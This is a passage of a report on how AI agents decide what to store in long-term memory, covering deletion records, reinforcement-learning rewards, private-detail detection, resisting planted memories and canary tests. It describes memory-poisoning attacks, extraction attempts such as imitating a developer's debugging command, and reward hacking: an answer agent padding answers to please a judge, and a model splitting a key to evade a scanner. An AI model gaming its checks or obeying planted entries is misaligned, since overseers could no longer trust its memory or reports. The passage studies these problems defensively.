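However, investigators don't always need the content of traces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an erasure request should also remove this content, while hashes may stay. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text. An investigator can use it to check whether a suspicious email matches something the agent once saved, even after the saved text has been deleted.

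An ordinary hash does little to protect short or predictable texts. A five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. A keyed hash, like the one in Saleh and colleagues' write filter, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The company should still treat the hash as personal data while it has the key, because it could use the key to test guesses.

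For most deletions, the company could keep a record with a random ID, when the entry was written and deleted, the source type, a keyed hash and the IDs of derived entries. The record shouldn't say "colleague's medical leave", since that would reveal what the deletion was meant to remove. Chakraborttii and colleagues' system also produces a signed record of each deletion. The signature makes later changes to the record detectable, but it can't rule out other copies of the deleted entry.

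When there are signs of an attack, the company can move the planted entry and the original email to a restricted store that the agent can't search, and set a date to review them. The GDPR's exception for legal claims and California's exception for security may allow this, but neither justifies keeping everyone's deleted memories in case an attack is discovered later. If the criminal's email also mentioned the colleague's leave, the company could black out that line and keep the account number, the sender's address and the time of arrival.

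## Training an agent to decide what to store

Deleting an entry and everything derived from it is hard, so it's better not to save a harmful entry at all. In most memory systems, a language model decides what to save by following written instructions. Researchers have begun to train models to make this decision better, usually by rewarding them for saving memories that help answer later questions. Such a reward doesn't discourage a model from saving an API key or details of a colleague's illness, but developers could add penalties that do.

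### Why written instructions often fail

A typical instruction is to "save important information". This doesn't help with the supplier's invoice, because the API key, the colleague's medical leave and the new bank account are all important in some sense. The instruction also helps attackers because, as Dash and colleagues point out, planted text only has to look relevant or important to satisfy it.

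Models also make mistakes when their instructions are more detailed. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which a man adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. A model with a prompt adapted from Mem0 treated this as a contradiction, deleted two notes about Buddy and added one about Scout. In another conversation, a woman with a known allergy to most reptiles and furry animals mentioned that she was also allergic to cockroaches. The model deleted the old note and added one that covered only turtles and cockroaches, so the memory store no longer contained a warning about cats.

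Stricter instructions give some protection against planted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four such defenses and found that they helped, but not with every model and not reliably against attackers who adapted to them.

### How Memory-R1 learns from later answers

Memory-R1, from August 2025, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. It trains a "memory manager" as follows:

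1. A language model extracts a fact from a conversation, and the system retrieves related entries.
2. The manager chooses one of the four operations that Mem0 uses: add, update, delete or no change. It also writes the new text if there is any.
3. The software applies the operation to the store.
4. A second model, the answer agent, uses the store to answer a question about the conversation.
5. The manager earns 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 if it doesn't.

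Nobody has to label the right operation for each fact, because the later answer serves as the test. In one version of the training, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the manager makes several attempts at the same decision, and the software compares their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A_i is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

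The researchers needed only 152 training questions, all from LoCoMo. They also trained the answer agent to pick out the useful entries from 60 search results. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full system scored 62.7 out of 100 according to a judge model, compared with 45.7 for Mem0. It also improved on two benchmarks not used in its training.

Better decisions about what to save explain only part of this gain. The score was 47.8 with an untrained answer agent, so much of the improvement seems to come from reading memory better. Reinforcement learning may not be essential, since a version trained to imitate GPT-5 scored 58.8, about three-quarters of the way from Mem0 to the full system.

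### Better rewards for long conversations

A single reward for the final answer gives an agent little guidance on what to store when a conversation lasts for months. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*. Most saved facts never come up in a test question, so they earn no reward of their own. If the final score applies to every write, one bad write can lower the reward for many good ones. And if every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

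Their model, from the Chinese company Tencent, learns from much more frequent tests. The software divides conversations into pieces of about ten exchanges and asks questions about each piece, as well as questions that combine several pieces. The score for each piece is

s = recall + 2 × outcome − 0.3 × growth

Recall measures whether the store can answer questions about that piece. Some of these questions are "traps", which the model fails if it has saved greetings, vague praise or generic remarks by the assistant. Outcome measures how much the piece contributed to answers that draw on several pieces. Growth is a penalty for adding too much text. It rises slowly at first, and halfway through the range over which it increases, it is only 18% of its maximum.

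The software makes eight attempts at each series of pieces and compares the attempts piece by piece, so an attempt can gain credit for one write and lose it for another. Averaged over four memory systems, the trained model scored 55.5%, compared with 47.7% before training and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5. It scored about the same as Opus 5 on two systems but 2.9 points higher on EverMemOS, which it had not used in training. The researchers didn't test versions without the traps or the growth penalty, so it isn't clear how much either one helps.

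Others have changed the reward in different ways. AgeMem, the system in *Agentic Memory* (2026), treats storing, retrieving, updating, summarizing and discarding as tools that the agent learns to use. Its reward combines a judge model's rating with many handwritten rules about memory management, according to *CMI-Mem* (2026). *DeltaMem* (2026) argues that questions can't cover every entry, so it scores changes to the store directly with a form of edit distance, a measure of how many edits separate two texts. This could suit privacy well, because a developer could leave the API key out of the ideal store.

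*Memory Type Varies* (2026) concludes from the literature that trained memory systems consistently outperform fixed rules on benchmarks of long conversations. But those benchmarks measure whether an agent can answer questions, not whether it has saved something it shouldn't have.

### What these rewards leave out

Memory-R1's reward has no term that penalizes storing a secret key. If a training question were about which key opens the accounting system, a model that saved the exact key would get full marks, and one that left it out would get none.

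Hy-Memory's reward could make this worse. Some of its questions test whether exact names, numbers and file paths survive, which could reward saving a key that appears in a command. Others test whether the model keeps casual but lasting personal details, which could reward saving a remark about a colleague's health. The traps wouldn't catch either, because they cover only empty talk. The growth penalty wouldn't help much, since a key takes up very little space.

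Developers of trained memory systems have mostly left these problems to others. In Lam and colleagues' table of memory systems, only one of the eight learning-based systems has any safety provision, a set of database constraints. *All-in-One Memory* (2026), which also trains with reinforcement learning, leaves consent, access, retention and deletion to whoever deploys the system.

### A reward that counts the harm

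A fuller reward could subtract a penalty for each kind of harmful entry:

R = U − 2K − P − 2A

U is how useful the store is in later tasks. K is the number of credentials in the store, P is the number of personal details that no task needs, and A is the number of entries an attacker planted. The weights of 2, 1 and 2 are examples. Like the rule for deciding whether an entry is worth storing, this formula weighs benefit against damage, but here the model learns from the result. Developers can count harmful entries exactly if they write the training conversations themselves and record where they put each secret.

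Suppose the model makes four attempts to save what it learned from the supplier's invoice. The later task is to schedule a call with the user, so an attempt gets a usefulness score of 1 if the model saved her preference for morning meetings.

| What the attempt stores | Usefulness | Penalties | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four items | 1 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | −4 | −3.25 | −1.69 |
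| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| The preference and a reference to the key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.91 |
| The preference and the colleague's leave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The mean score is (−4 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.75, and the standard deviation is about 1.92. The update strengthens the best attempt most, but it also makes the model more likely to store nothing and more likely to store the colleague's leave. Those two attempts have positive advantages only because storing everything scored −4, which pulled the mean below 0.

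Developers could correct this in several ways:

- They could penalize any attempt that stores a credential separately and compare only the others. The mean of the remaining three scores is 0.33, so the advantages become −0.71 for storing nothing, −0.71 for storing the leave and 1.41 for the best attempt.
- They could set a minimum score of −1. The mean would then be 0, so the update would neither encourage nor discourage storing nothing. However, storing the key and the preference would cost as much as storing everything.
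- They could subtract 1 for failing the later task. Storing nothing would then score −1, exactly the new mean, but storing the leave would still have a positive advantage.

The first option works best here because it discourages both mediocre attempts. Adding a second task, such as checking next month's invoice, would also help. The reference to the key earns no reward in this example only because scheduling a call doesn't require the accounting system.

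A model that learns to store nothing could get stuck. If all four attempts store nothing, they all score 0, and the update has no effect. It therefore makes sense to have the model imitate good examples first, so that some of its attempts save something useful. Hy-Memory's training also begins with a stronger model guiding the smaller one, though mainly to teach it the format of each memory system.

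The reward for storing a credential can also outweigh the penalty. If the accounting key helped with four later tasks, storing it could add 4 to the agent's reward and subtract only 2. Developers should therefore combine the penalty with an outright ban that the software enforces.

### Training a model to find private details

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) addresses part of the privacy problem with small models trained to find private details on a user's own device before anything goes to a memory system in the cloud. The software replaces each detail with a label that shows its type, such as "EMAIL_1", and keeps the real value on the device. When a reply comes back, the device restores the real value.

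The models sort information into four levels:

- PL1 covers ordinary preferences and habits, which need no protection.
- PL2 covers details that can identify or trace a person, such as names and addresses.
- PL3 covers details whose exposure could do serious harm, such as medical and financial records.
- PL4 covers credentials and other secrets that someone could exploit immediately.

The preference for morning meetings would be PL1, the colleague's medical leave would be PL3, and the accounting key would be PL4. Users can choose which levels to hide.

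The benchmark contains conversations with 200 invented users, half in Chinese and half in English, and more than 155,000 private details. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 labeled the details, and six people checked the labels in the test set. The models first learned to imitate about 26,000 labeled examples, then trained with GRPO on another 1,000. The reward was a version of their F1 score that gives partial credit for the wording, level and type.

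The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 59.3% to 85.6% after imitating labeled examples and to 86.0% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning helped the smallest model somewhat more, raising its score from 83.1% to 84.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4%.

Hiding private details this way had little effect on usefulness. When the researchers hid the top three levels, Mem0's accuracy on questions about the conversations fell from 68.6% to 67.9%. It fell to 63.9% with numbered labels that didn't show the type of information, and to 26.8% with asterisks that the device couldn't reverse. Accurate detection mattered too. With GPT-5.2 as the detector, accuracy was only 32.2%.

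These results are promising, but an average of 86% isn't good enough as the only protection for credentials. The reward gives credentials no extra weight, so missing an API key lowers it about as much as missing an address. The taxonomy also sorts details by how identifying, harmful or exploitable they are, not by whether a task needs them. So MemPrivacy could hide the colleague's medical leave from the cloud, but it wouldn't learn to write "Send approvals to the deputy until June 30" instead.

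Other training has focused on what agents disclose. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that used about 700 invented examples to teach models which information suits a task. The method substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure but didn't teach models what to store.

### Training a model to reject planted content

A memory manager has to save real changes and reject false ones, even though both may contradict an existing entry. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training a memory manager on both together. The researchers created 400 training conversations by inserting changes, attacks and ordinary remarks, in many combinations, into 41 turns from a single LoCoMo conversation. They removed examples in which superficial clues, such as word overlap or position, revealed the right answer.

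The manager learned by imitation. When a user reports a change, the manager should add the new fact and mark the old one as valid only until the date of the change. When a text contains both an attack and a useful fact, it should save only the fact.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, in percent. In the first three columns of figures, an answer counts only if it was correct and the manager selected all the evidence for it, none of it out of date or poisoned. The last column gives the share of attacked questions for which the manager selected a poisoned entry.

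| Memory manager | Ordinary questions | Questions after a change | Attacked questions | Poisoned entry selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.6 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 92.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.4 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 70.2 |
| A-MEM | 50.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained | 57.3 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 |

Training improved every score, whereas A-MemGuard, a defense designed to counter poisoning, raised the score on attacked questions to 21.3% but lowered the score on ordinary ones to 33.3%. The trained manager still selected a poisoned entry for 28 of the 47 attacked questions, even though the attacks were not tailored to it.

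This kind of training can't settle the case of the supplier's bank account, because a genuine email and a criminal's could be identical. A model can only learn to choose among the actions it has, so the model needs an option besides adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing, such as asking the user or quarantining the number.

*DriftGuard* (2026) trains a model to score the risk of entries as the agent retrieves them. A second model rewrites the risky ones before the agent uses them, removing harmful instructions but keeping useful steps. This could catch a bad entry that the write policy missed, but it doesn't improve the write policy.

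No published work seems to train a write policy on secrets, unneeded personal data and planted content together. The table shows what the closest systems cover.

| Work | What training rewards | Secrets | Unneeded personal data | Planted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (Memory-R1) | Correct later answers | No | No | No |
| Fei and colleagues (Hy-Memory) | Correct later answers and a compact store | No | No | No |
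| Chen and colleagues (MemPrivacy) | Finding private details | Yes | Finds personal data, but doesn't judge need | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Correct writes and selections | No | No | Yes |

Combining them would take more than adding up the rewards. For example, training a model to handle bank details carefully could make it too reluctant to save a genuine change of address. Only a joint test would show whether protecting against one risk weakens protection against another.

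### Harm that appears many sessions later

A key that an agent saves in March might not leak until October. If training penalizes the agent only when the key leaks, the training algorithm has to identify which of hundreds of writes caused the leak. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later events. With a discount of 10% per session, a loss of 10 that occurs 40 sessions after the write counts for only 10 × 0.9^40, or about 0.15.

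Hy-Memory carries its own imperfect store from one stage of training to the next, which resembles real use. But when an old, mistaken write causes a failure later, training can't correct that write. The controller by Jiang and colleagues has a similar limit when it cleans up the store.

The software can penalize the agent as soon as it stores a key, without waiting for a leak, because storing the key is already a mistake. This is harder for entries that become harmful only in combination with others or in a particular conversation. For those, developers could simulate many later sessions with different recipients and penalize the agent for storing the entry if any session leads to a disclosure.

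### Users who want different things

A user caring for her father may want the assistant to remember his diagnosis, while another user would object to any record of a family illness. A single training penalty for storing health data would be wrong for one of them. Developers could instead include the user's settings in the model's instructions during training and change the penalty to match, so that the model learns to follow the settings.

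Claude already has such a setting. By default, SiliconANGLE reports, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics, but users can allow it to. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something on one of these topics. Users can't allow it to save some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. That protects most people, but someone preparing a visa application would have to repeat her immigration status in every session.

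A setting can cover only the user's own wishes. It shouldn't let her waive the penalty for storing a colleague's medical leave.

### Saving too little

Heavy penalties could teach a model to avoid storing anything that sounds medical or financial, including a friend's peanut allergy. Du warns that trained systems could learn to delete information that matters for safety, and that it's hard to explain why a model made a particular memory decision.

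Training on matched pairs of examples can help. A user might say "I'm allergic to penicillin, please remember that" in one conversation and mention a stranger's allergy in passing in another. The model should save only the first, so it can't succeed just by reacting to the word "allergic". Developers should also report separately how well the model saves useful entries. A model that saves nothing would have a perfect privacy record, and an average score could hide its failure to save useful information. Zhao and colleagues similarly count a manager as more robust only if it does no worse on any type of input.

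### Learning to fool the detector

Models learn whatever earns the reward, even when it isn't quite what the developers wanted. When Yan and colleagues rewarded the answer agent for high scores from a judge model instead of for matching the correct answer exactly, it wrote longer answers. Its score from the judge rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but the overlap with the correct answers fell from 41.1 to 33.7.

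Similarly, if the penalty for storing secrets depends on a scanner that looks for the usual pattern of a key, the model could earn more reward by splitting the key between two entries or spelling out its digits. The key would still help with later tasks, but the scanner wouldn't find it. Training would reinforce these attempts because they scored well, even if the model didn't intend any deception.

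A better check would give the whole store to a separate model and see whether it can reconstruct the secret. Developers should also keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for testing. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a classifier trained on only 125 examples could detect documents with planted memories by reading a model's internal activity. It ranked a malicious document above a harmless one more than 95% of the time. Such a classifier could be a useful independent check, but it might become less reliable if training rewarded the model for evading it.

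When a scanner blocks the model from saving a key, the training software should record the attempt with a low score. If the software discards the attempt as an error, the model will never learn not to save keys. Fei and colleagues found that the model's bad actions disappeared from training when their software treated malformed output as a technical error.

### Testing with canaries

A canary is a unique, made-up value that testers plant in a conversation to see whether it turns up later. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used canaries to test three ways of storing conversations. The researchers inserted three sentences of the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in each of 500 conversation histories. With about 5.6 billion possible tokens, a model was extremely unlikely to guess one. They then tried to extract the tokens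 by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and imitating a developer's debugging command.

The table shows the share of canaries the agents revealed and the share of ordinary questions about the user they answered correctly, in percent.

| What the system stored | Gemma 3 12B: canaries revealed | Gemma 3 12B: questions answered | GPT-4o-mini: canaries revealed | GPT-4o-mini: questions answered |
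|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's exact words | 73 | 57 | 70 | 59 |
| Key facts | 29 | 52 | 28 | 54 |
| A one-sentence summary | 27 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

Storing key facts cut leaks by about 60% and lowered usefulness by only about 5 points. But the agents still revealed more than a quarter of the tokens, so summarizing does not replace a rule against saving secrets. The study also used old models and compared storage methods rather than trained write policies.

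The same method would work for a trained policy. For the invoice assistant, testers could plant a fake accounting key, a rare illness for an invented colleague, a false bank account, and a preference that the assistant should save. They should search the files as well as question the assistant, because a model can refuse to reveal a key it has stored. If no fake key reached memory in 300 independent sessions, the testers could be about 95% confident that the assistant would store one in less than 1% of similar sessions.

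Random tokens make it easy to find exact copies, but not paraphrases. A search for "pancreatitis" would miss "the colleague's pancreas problem". Personal facts also need to be plausible, so testers can't use random strings for them. Jarin and colleagues chose names and illnesses for their personas partly by comparing the probabilities a language model assigned to them with those of common alternatives. Testers should use new canaries in formats that never appeared in training, since a model may learn not to save obvious test values but still save real keys.

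### Learned judgment and fixed rules

Fixed rules suit decisions that have the same answer in almost every situation. An API key never belongs in memory, so a program such as NVIDIA's scanner can block it without information about the user's task. Rules are also easy to inspect and test, and a program applies them no matter how persuasive an email is. Expiry dates, limits on who may see an entry and the requirement to confirm new bank details work well as rules.

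A trained model is well suited to storage decisions that depend on meaning. It is hard to write a rule for deciding whether a second dog replaces the first, whether a preference will last, or whether a note about invoices should include the reason for someone's absence. A model can learn to make these distinctions, but it will sometimes be wrong, as the manager was when it still selected 28 poisoned entries.

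A trained model and fixed rules work best in sequence. Lam and colleagues argue for separating the part of a system that changes memory from the part that governs those changes. In such a design, the trained model proposes an entry, and ordinary software then checks it for credentials, records its source, and sets its audience and expiry date. The model can't save anything the rules forbid, though it can leave out entries they would allow.

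If the assistant proposed saving the accounting key, for example, the software would block the write. It would also quarantine the new bank account details, even if the model classified the email as genuine.
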